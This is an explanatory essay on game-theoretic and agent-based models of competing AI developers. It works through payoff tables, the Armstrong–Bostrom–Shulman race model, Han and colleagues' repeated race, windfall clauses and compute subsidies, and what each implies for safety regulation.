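# Game-theoretic and agent-based models of competing AI developers, and what they imply for safety regulation

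## AI developers as interacting agents: the basic tools

Firms and states that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete with one another, and how much safety work each does depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers use game theory and agent-based models to work out when competing developers will skip safety work to gain speed, and which regulations would change that. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on others' choices. A game is any situation that one can describe by listing the players, the options open to each, and what each receives for every combination of options. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow individual rules and the modeller observes the overall outcome instead of solving for it.

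In these models, a developer is any firm, laboratory or state that builds AI systems and decides how much safety work to do. Most of the models reduce that decision to two options: safe development (do the safety work and go slower) and unsafe development (skip it and go faster). Real laboratories mostly do something in between. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) acknowledges that Han's group at Teesside University modelled only the two extremes to keep a large problem manageable.

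### The agents and the lack of data

The models start from the competitive pressure on firms to release products quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, describes firms that may lose market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. Many of the possible harms fall on third parties, so a firm bears only part of the harm its product may cause. Governments face a similar trade-off when they believe that other countries are not adopting comparable safety measures. The report describes these incentives but does not measure how much safety work competition has displaced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, adds that competition does not necessarily reduce safety, because liability, coordination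 and the commercial value of reliable systems can alter the outcome.

Developers are the core agents, but some models add regulators who set rules and fines, auditors who inspect, and users who decide whether to trust a product. States can be both developers and rule-makers. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) treat firms, users and regulators as one strategic ecosystem and criticise existing models for neglecting users. Models could also include insurers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, includes a suggestion for a mutual insurer that developers would own and use to keep one another in check.

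*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for using theory to study the AI race. Data on the race are hard to get, and nobody can predict a technology's effects well until developers have taken large steps and people have generally adopted it (the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge's 1980 book on the social control of technology). A regulator who waits for good data may therefore wait until the race is over. A model at least lets the regulator explore what would follow under different conditions.

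Han's research programme grew out of multi-agent systems, a field of computer science that studies how autonomous programs, robots or people interact. The group had already modelled whether recognising intentions, making commitments, trusting and feeling guilty could sustain cooperation among self-interested agents. It then applied the same mathematics to companies racing for supremacy in some domain of AI. Economists drew on different work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on models of patent races from the 1970s and 1980s, in which firms compete to be first to an invention.

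### One table, two games

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, and a payoff is a number that measures how well a player does. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a review of the mathematics, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) write a game with two players and two strategies as a table of four letters. The table below replaces the letters with illustrative numbers. Each entry is one player's payoff, and the other player faces the same table.

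| Own choice | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| B | c = 3 | d = 2 |

If both play A, each earns 4, and a player who switched alone would earn 3. If both play B, each earns 2, and a player who switched alone would earn 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Both players prefer the equilibrium where they play A, but A is riskier because a player who chooses it earns 0 if the other plays B.

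Risk dominance is a way of measuring that exposure. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to play either. Against such an opponent A earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and B earns (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so B is risk dominant even though mutual A pays best. In letters, A is risk dominant when a + b > c + d. (The "risk" in the name is uncertainty about the other player. It has nothing to do with accidents, which is worth remembering in a literature where the risk-dominant strategy is often to skip the safety work.)

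Now let A stand for safe development and B for unsafe. With these numbers, the table is a coordination game in which a developer does better by skipping safety only if its rival skips it too. If q is the probability that the rival is safe, a safe developer gets 4q on average and an unsafe one gets 2 + q, so safety is better when q is above two thirds.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a developer who skips safety alone earns 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the prize for finishing first has grown. Skipping then earns 5 rather than 4 if the rival is safe, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival is unsafe. Because skipping is better whatever the rival does, game theorists call it a strictly dominant strategy. In the only equilibrium, both developers skip safety and earn 2 each, although they would earn 4 each if both were safe.

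The two games need different remedies. In the coordination game, the obstacle is doubt about whether the rival will be safe, and anything that removes that doubt can work, such as mutual inspection or a credible public promise. Once every developer is safe, none gains by switching. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same assurance doesn't help, because a developer who is certain that its rival is safe still earns more by skipping safety (5 against 4). Safety there requires a lasting change to the payoffs. A fine of more than 2 on unsafe development would make safety the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine between 1 and 2 would turn the dilemma into a coordination game, where assurance can work.

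If d rises from 2 to 4.5 and the 5 stays the same, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. Unsafe development still dominates, but it is now also what the developers would jointly choose, so a rule that suppressed it would lower their total payoff. Modellers call this over-regulation. Whether the label is justified depends on whose payoffs are counted. Han and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, define social welfare as the average benefit across the population, which consists of the developers in the race. Harm to outsiders, which Bengio and colleagues put at the centre of the problem, counts only if the modeller includes it in the payoffs.

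It is also easy to mistake the payoff table for one round for that of the whole game. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development strictly dominates in any single round, but its danger comes later, as a growing chance that the developer loses everything it has earned. Someone who looked only at one round would diagnose a prisoner's dilemma without accounting for that risk.

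### Copying instead of calculating

Classical game theory assumes that players are rational and know that the others are too. Traulsen and Hauert object that this leads to an endless regress, in which one player thinks about the other, who is thinking about the first, and so on. A more practical difficulty is that in a coordination game, two equilibria are consistent with this reasoning, and the reasoning alone may not be enough to predict which one will occur.

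Evolutionary game theory replaces calculation with selection. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 for contests between animals, with payoffs standing for reproductive success. In the social version nobody breeds and nobody dies. Agents see who is doing well and copy them. The process that Han and colleagues use for AI developers goes like this:

1. Take a finite population of developers, each with one strategy. Their standard population has 100.
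2. Let every developer play against all the others and average its payoffs. A strategy's success therefore depends on how many others are using it.
3. Pick a learner and a role model at random and compare their payoffs. The learner copies the role model's strategy with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β × (role model's payoff − learner's payoff)]).
4. Very occasionally, let a developer try a strategy at random. The modellers assume that this exploration is so rare that each new strategy has either taken over or vanished before the next one appears.
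5. Work out how likely a single newcomer is to take over a population of the other type, and from that the share of time the population spends in each uniform state over the long run.

The parameter β is the strength of selection. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen et al., 2006) takes the formula from statistical physics, where β corresponds to an inverse temperature. At β = 0, the learner has a 50% chance of copying the role model, whatever their payoffs. If the role model earns 1 more than the learner, the chance of copying is 52.5% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 1, and almost 100% at β = 10. Agents sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake, and they do so more often when β is smaller.

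The effect of β depends on the scale of the payoffs. Han and colleagues set β at 0.1, and even at that value a payoff gap of 50 puts the chance of copying above 99%. Gaps can reach tens of units in one of their standard settings, where a prize of 10,000 is spread over a race of 100 rounds.

Sources disagree a little about how to interpret infinitely strong selection. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which applies the same rule, equates it with best response, where each agent picks whichever option has the highest payoff against the others' current choices. Traulsen and Hauert equate it with pure imitation. The two have different results when a strategy has died out. If no developer does safety work any more, a best-responding developer can return to it, but an imitator has no one to copy until somebody tries it at random.

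With the payoffs in the coordination table and a population of 100, safe developers out-earn unsafe ones only when there are at least 68 of them. At β = 0.1, one unsafe newcomer among 99 safe developers takes over about once in 210 attempts, while one safe newcomer among 99 unsafe developers takes over about once in 38,000. A newcomer whose strategy made no difference to payoffs would take over once in 100. The population therefore spends about 181 times as long in the unsafe state as in the safe one. The rational analysis did not determine which strategy would prevail, but imitation favours the risk-dominant one. Traulsen and Hauert prove that in large populations this holds for any strength of selection.

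Their formula for the ratio of the two takeover probabilities also shows what a fine does. These are the long-run shares of time in which all 100 developers are safe, again at β = 0.1, when a regulator subtracts a fixed fine from every unsafe payoff:

| Fine | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | over 99.99% | 99.0% |

A fine of 1 substantially changes the coordination game but has almost no effect on the prisoner's dilemma. A regulator who mistook a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination game would see the fine fail and might conclude that fines do not work.

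I would not rely on the exact percentages, and regulators shouldn't either. With 5 developers instead of 100 and everything else unchanged, the coordination game without fines spends 39% of its time in the safe state instead of 0.5%, because chance matters more in small groups. The number of leading AI developers is closer to 5 than to 100. The percentages also describe a long run that allows for tens of thousands of failed experiments with safety, which is longer than any actual race would last.

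All of this assumes a well-mixed population, in which everyone interacts with everyone. When developers interact only with particular partners or rivals, the equations often become too hard to solve. Han recommends agent-based simulation for populations on complex networks. The computer repeatedly applies the copying rule to each agent and its neighbours, and the modeller can give developers different connections, budgets or rules of behaviour. However, a simulation covers only the settings somebody has run, whereas a formula such as a + b > c + d shows which payoffs matter and in which direction.

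### What follows from a model, and what doesn't

A model of this kind can establish that a mechanism follows from its assumptions. The prisoner's dilemma shows that developers who all prefer a safe world can still end up in an unsafe one, even if none of them is malicious or misinformed, so good intentions are not enough to guarantee safety. Whether actual developers face this dilemma is an empirical question about their payoffs.

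Most of the argument is over the payoffs. Han and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on social physics, say that modelers cannot simply borrow them from models of climate change or nuclear weapons. In climate models, the parties share a risk but are reluctant to pay for a shared benefit, while AI development often rewards the winner disproportionately and exposes developers to more individual risks. They also suggest that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first on the developers and their immediate users, unlike the risks from a nuclear arsenal. I find this last claim the least convincing, because Bengio and colleagues expect third parties to bear many of the harms. If the claim is wrong, a model built on it will overstate how much self-interest restrains an unsafe developer.

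The probability of a disaster is an input to such a model, so analysing the model cannot reveal it. The repeated-race model of Han and colleagues divides possible conditions into three zones, according to whether developers' private choices match their collective interest, but it does not determine which zone a real race is in. Han (2023) acknowledges in *Evolutionary game theory* that placing a real race requires estimates of the risk and of the gain from taking it, and that the data are usually missing early in a technology's development.

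Experiments can test how people behave once they are in the game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. These findings bear on which behavioural rules modellers should use. But because the race was idealised, the experiment cannot measure how dangerous the real technology is.

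## A one-shot race with a shared disaster

The payoff tables above gave developers two options and treated them all as equally able. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, dropped both simplifications. Their short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes a race that many later models extend or dispute. It has four parts:

1. Each of n developers has a capability c, which measures how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
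2. All developers choose a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). They choose once and at the same time.
3. Safety work slows a developer down, so its score is c − s. The developer with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
4. With probability s the winner's AI works. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every developer with nothing, including those who were careful.

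A disaster harms every developer, whoever caused it. Only the winner's safety affects the chance of a disaster, because no other developer switches on its AI.

### Enmity and the leader's safety

A developer whose own AI succeeds receives 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival's AI succeeds, the developer receives 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A developer with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds as long as somebody does, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

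Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, on the possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which expresses an enmity close to zero. He later settled for a risk threshold of about three chances in a million, and the project went ahead.

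Enmity (e) depends on how a developer values a disaster as well as how it values a rival's success. Suppose it values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0. Losing to the rival is then 50 points worse than winning, and a disaster is 100 points worse, so e = 0.5. If the developer came to value a disaster at −100, a disaster would be 200 points worse than winning and e would fall to 0.25.

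Now let two developers know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The runner-up would then win and earn almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it earns (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when

(1 − e)s = s − Δ, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the runner-up would overtake it, and if it were less safe, it would run a greater risk of disaster for no benefit.

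With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it accepts defeat and just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five.

If both had chosen full safety, the leader would still have won, and at e = 0.5 it would have earned 1 instead of 0.4, while the runner-up would have earned 0.5 instead of 0.2. But full safety is not an equilibrium, because a runner-up facing a fully safe leader could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and earn almost 0.8. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both developers would gain from a rule that held them to full safety.

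(When e is between 0 and 1, the game also has equilibria in which the leader is less safe than Δ/e. The runner-up expects to lose, so its own safety level costs it nothing, and it may stay close enough behind to stop the leader from slowing down. Δ/e is the safest of these equilibria.)

If the developers are evenly matched (Δ = 0), the formula puts the leader's safety at 0 for any positive enmity. Fear of disaster does help when there is a lead. In the example, lowering e from 0.5 to 0.25 would double the leader's safety to 0.8. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a less hopeful result with a model of when to invest. In that model, the size of a disaster that hits everyone does not affect the timing of investment, so a worse disaster does not deter racing. Whether frightening forecasts will slow developers down depends on which of these models is closer to the truth.

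### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for two conditions in which developers know less. In the no-information condition, developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. In the private condition, each developer knows only its own.

Without information, all developers choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster when the developer would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

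With private information, a developer of capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest developers take the greatest risks. For example, with two developers and e = 0.5, a developer with capability 0.3 chooses s = 0.2, and one with capability 1.2 chooses s = 0.8.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster at e = 0.5:

| Maximum capability µ | Developers | No information | Private information | Public information |
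|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

A larger µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners, which makes the race safer in every condition. Ignorance is never worse than private or public information, but the ranking of those two reverses as µ rises.

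This is because the two conditions produce danger in different ways. Under private information, the strongest developer wins and only weak developers are reckless, so a reckless developer can win only if all the others are weak too. That becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Under public information, the leader cuts safety whenever one rival is close behind, which remains fairly common even when skill matters a lot.

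Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to being ignorant of their own capability. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which route would lead to it. A laboratory that can compare its models with its rivals' on public benchmarks has lost most of the protection that this ignorance provided.

All of this assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Their parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how strongly a lead in performance (capability minus safety) affects the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 88% at m = 10 and almost always at m = 50. As m grows without bound, the model approaches the original race, and in the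 limit the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chances of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, which has an enmity of 0.9, public information is the safer condition until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and the more dangerous one above that. The earlier warning about openness therefore holds mainly for hostile rivals in a race that a small lead can settle.

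The paper illustrates the argument with four historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, then learned by 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a case of private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. The Sputnik launch, also in 1957, is their case of public information between close rivals. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa's secret nuclear programme and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are the two low-risk cases.

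These cases are weak evidence. There is only one for each combination of information and gap, and other cases might not have fitted so well. Also, the visible response in the missile and satellite races was more missiles or faster work, which is not the same as less safety.

Their account of the atomic bomb is more convincing on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key fission results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. The United States then greatly increased its funding and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere.

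A rule requiring developers to disclose their capabilities could therefore help early in a race and do harm near the end. Talk of rapid and certain progress can also be dangerous in itself, because developers respond to how decisive they believe the race to be. These conclusions concern disclosure of capabilities and are not an argument for keeping safety practices secret.

### More developers, or the same resources split further

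In the table, going from two developers to five raises the danger in almost every case. Under public information, the average gap between the best two of n developers is µ/(n + 1), so with µ = 1 it shrinks from 0.33 to 0.17, and a smaller lead means less safety. The exception is private information with a high µ, where risk falls from 3% to 1%. Only weak developers take risks there, and with more entrants the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging developers to merge would usually help.

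Polborn finds the reverse in a model with different rules. Every developer competes for the prize with its own product, and looser restrictions make the product stronger. The least restrained developer sets the probability of catastrophe for all of them. A developer that is more careful than that one therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all developers choose the same level of restraint. That level depends only on the preferences of the developer that most wants to win.

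Polborn sets the loss from a catastrophe at 1 and the value of winning at π. With N developers, the competitive pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N).

At π = 0.5 this is zero for a single developer, 0.100 for two, 0.073 for five and 0.043 for ten. With more developers, a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins, but each developer would still lose its life or its business in a catastrophe. Two is the worst number when π is below 1, meaning that developers fear catastrophe more than they want to win. When π is 2, three developers are worse than two.

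*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that losers can't do harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, the race became more dangerous, because each state then bears a larger share of the burden of its own caution than of the benefit.

Polborn has since co-written a paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), in which having more firms makes the race more dangerous. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or above human level in a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. In the calibrated model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each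 laboratory also races harder as laboratories are added.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. In an account of the paper from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that firms stay in the race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why executives who are spending billions to build AI also warn about it and call for regulation, since a common rule would free them from a race that none of them can stop alone.

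Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If there are more firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI more dangerous. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can invest in safety as well as speed, so a cap on computing power could backfire in a concentrated industry. The paper finds that consolidation or a cautious publicly funded entrant can improve welfare in some environments.

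The number of firms alone is thus a poor guide. A regulator considering a merger would need to know whether it would leave the remaining rivals further behind, and whether the pool of resources would stay the same size. The regulator would also need to consider what a single owner might do with a very powerful system. *Racing to the Precipice* does not address that last question, because its payoffs depend only on who succeeded and whether there was a disaster.

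### Sharing the winnings

If enmity drives the race, a regulator can try to make losing less painful. One proposal is the windfall clause (O'Keefe et al., 2020), under which developers promise in advance to give good causes a large share of any extremely large profits they make from AI. The clause was originally meant to distribute wealth more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines how the promise would affect safety.

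They add two numbers to the original race. The winner gives away a share τ of its prize. Developers regard a donation as worse than keeping the money, and the donation enmity w measures how much worse, on the same scale as e (0 is as good as winning, 1 as bad as a disaster). The winner's prize is then worth 1 − τw to it instead of 1. The loser's position also changes, since part of the prize now goes to causes that it too may value. After some algebra, the race has the same form as before with a lower enmity:

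effective enmity = e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

Take the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, and let w be 0.3. The outcomes for three pledges are:

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The leader gives away two thirds of its prize and still doubles its expected payoff, because without the pledge it would probably get nothing. In this example, 68% is the smallest pledge that makes disaster impossible, and it is also the best pledge for the leader.

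A leader that is at least e ahead would refuse to sign a pledge, because it is already fully safe and the pledge would only cost it money. Other leaders would refuse if they disliked the causes enough. In the example, the leader gains from some pledge as long as w is at most 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 0.71.

Developers who sign before they know their capabilities must pledge everything to guarantee full safety. With two developers, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, they still gain as long as w is below about 0.4. They accept less attractive causes when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from ending it.

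To make signing first less risky, Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up profits alone. They also show that firms that signed early would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning their position in the race.

The winner might still not pay. In a one-shot game nothing happens after the win, so the winner has no reason to hand over money it could keep. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If rivals expect the winner not to pay, the pledge does not lower their enmity and the race goes on as before. Bova and colleagues argue that firms have a strong incentive to find a credible way of committing themselves, but that incentive does not guarantee that they can find one.

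The large effect also depends on Δ/e, which makes the leader's safety respond strongly to any fall in enmity. The winner must also be able to give the prize away. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish enmity that comes from the technology's value from hostility that already existed between the rivals. Sharing profits could reduce the first kind between companies, but it would do much less for two states that fear each other's armies.

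### The price of computing power

Governments and chip suppliers can also influence what developers pay for computing power, or compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance.

Performance scales with the compute spent on it raised to the power β, and safety scales with the compute spent on it raised to the power α. Safety is defined as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. Safety also becomes harder to achieve as systems improve, and a 1% rise in performance lowers it by θ%.

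Suppose the price rises and developers buy half as much compute for each purpose. They do less safety work, but their systems are also weaker and easier to keep safe. The net effect depends on α − θβ. Let α and β both be 0.5, and start from an 80% chance of avoiding disaster:

- At θ = 2, the chance rises to 85%, because the fall in performance matters more than the lost safety work.
- At θ = 0.5, it falls to 77%, because the lost safety work matters more.
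- At θ = 1, the two effects cancel out.

So for identical developers, more expensive compute promotes safety only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that extra compute must raise performance faster than safety can keep up. This example holds the division of compute fixed. Jensen and colleagues find the same condition in the full model, where developers also change that division when the price changes.

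Nobody knows whether the condition holds in practice. The paper notes that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. A government that taxed compute to slow a dangerous race could make the race more dangerous, and would have no reliable way to tell beforehand.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer has a clearer effect. Its rivals can practically no longer compete, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety, and the probability of disaster falls towards zero. This assumes that the developer doesn't value better performance for its own sake. A moderate subsidy can reduce safety, because it adds compute to the race without ending it.

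If the government can afford only a moderate subsidy, the better recipient depends on θ. When θ is high, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising the weaker one, for much the same reason that the leader's safety, Δ/e, rises with its lead, Δ. In the earlier example with e = 0.5, a subsidy that widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6. Helping the runner-up narrow the lead to 0.1 would lower the leader's safety to 0.2. But at the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues plot, giving no subsidy is better still. When θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker developer is better.

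The model only partly supports subsidising the most safety-conscious developer. If being safety-conscious means believing that safety is hard to achieve, the subsidy should go to that developer when its rival thinks safety is very easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs differ less, the subsidy often reduces safety.

When one developer fears a disaster more than the other, subsidizing the less fearful one is often better. Subsidizing the more fearful developer pressures its rival, which responds by cutting corners. Subsidizing the rival instead relieves that pressure, while the more fearful developer gives up less safety to keep up.

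Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried, so these results are not proven. The claims about subsidies also depend on whether only the winner can cause a disaster, which no regulator could be sure of. The safest conclusion for policy is that a modest subsidy for the developer with the best safety reputation does not reliably improve safety.

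### One simultaneous choice

Every developer in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others have chosen. Even under public information, developers see only one another's capabilities. None of them can slow down on condition that a rival does the same, or speed up again if the rival cheats. The model cannot show that voluntary restraint fails, because it leaves out these conditional moves, which restraint would need.

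Armstrong and colleagues were aware of this. They defend their equilibrium by imagining that developers gradually lower their safety in response to one another. But developers who can respond to a rival's cuts in safety could also respond to its caution. The report mentions a dynamic version as a possible refinement but does not develop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their own model, and expect information to play a different role once states can make agreements and adjust their behaviour to one another.

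Timing changes the results in models that include it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds off deploying unless it catches up. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can cause firms to deploy too early, but firms may also wait too long because they want to learn from a rival's experience. A one-shot race leaves out that second problem. Economists have also modelled races in which firms watch each other throughout and can stop.

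The objection is weaker for secret programmes, where a developer must choose without seeing its rival's safety work. It is also weaker when a small advantage decides the contest. In Polborn's model, maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, since a developer gains nothing by being careful alone. If developers moved one after another, they would avoid it whenever a safer equilibrium existed. But when the contest is decisive enough, no safer equilibrium exists, and moving in turn does not create one.

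## A repeated race in which each developer bears its own risk

In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues spread the race over many rounds, so that developers can respond to what their rivals have done. They also shift the risk to the developer that skips safety work. It may lose its own earnings, but in the basic version of the model its rival loses nothing.

### The rules

Two developers race to complete W steps towards supremacy in some field of AI. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays for safety work. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps per round, so it needs only W/s rounds. These are the model's parameters, with the values that Han and colleagues mostly use:

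| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Steps to the finish | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Market revenue per round, split in proportion to speed | 4 |
| c | Cost of safety work per round | 1 |
| s | Speed advantage of unsafe development | 1.5 |
| p_r | Chance that a developer who is never safe has a setback and loses everything | 0 to 1 |
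| p_fo | Chance per round that someone finds out about unsafe work | 0 to 1 |

The first developer to finish takes the whole prize, and developers who finish together split it. A developer's chance of losing everything to a setback is p_r multiplied by the share of rounds in which it skips safety. If p_r is 0.6, a developer that skips safety in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

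The penalty for detection is milder. A developer caught working unsafely earns no revenue in that round, and its rival gets the whole market unless the rival is caught too. But a developer that is caught stays in the race and can still win the prize.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe in the first round and then copy its rival's previous move. Game theorists call the third strategy tit for tat, and it is well known for sustaining cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Strategies spread through a population of 100 developers by the imitation process described earlier.

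Han and colleagues measure success as the average payoff per round, which rewards finishing early. In the short race, two safe developers receive 5,000 each after 100 rounds, or 50 per round. Two unsafe developers who avoid a setback each receive the same amount after about 67 rounds, or 75 per round.

### Two thresholds and three zones

In a short race, the prize is worth far more per round (B/W = 100) than the market revenue (b = 4), so one can leave out b and c. Two safe developers then earn B/(2W) each. Two unsafe developers would earn sB/(2W) each, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p_r. Universal safety pays better than universal unsafety when

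B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the collective threshold. It shows what would be best for the developers as a group, but not what they will do. For that, Han and colleagues use risk dominance, which compares the strategies against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize early and earns (1 − p_r) × sB/W, while its rival earns nothing. Safety is risk dominant when

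B/(2W) + 0 > (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + sB/(2W)], which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

This is the imitation threshold. At s = 1.5, the collective threshold is 0.33 and the imitation threshold is 0.78. (Putting b and c back, with no detection, gives 0.34 and 0.78, so leaving them out does little harm.) The two thresholds create three zones:

- In the innovation zone, where p_r is below 0.33, developers skip safety work and are better off as a group for doing so.
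- In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, they would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- In the compliance zone, above 0.78, safety is better for the group and also spreads by itself.

A rule against unsafe development raises the developers' total payoff only in the dilemma zone. It is unnecessary in the compliance zone and is over-regulation in the innovation zone. The group has since added fines, rewards and voluntary commitments to this race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* reports an experiment in which people played a version of it with maximum private risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

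### The same race at four levels of risk

The table gives one developer's payoff per round when B/W = 100 and s = 1.5, again without b and c.

| Own choice and rival's choice | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.7 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe against safe | 120 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Both unsafe | 60 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

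At p_r = 0.6, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer earns 60 instead of 50 by skipping safety against a safe rival, and 30 instead of 0 against an unsafe one. Both therefore skip safety and earn 30 each, although each would earn 50 if neither skipped it.

At p_r = 0.7, the race is still in the dilemma zone, but it has become a coordination game. Against a safe rival, skipping safety now earns 45, less than the 50 from staying safe. A developer expects to earn more by staying safe only if it puts the chance that its rival is safe above 82%.

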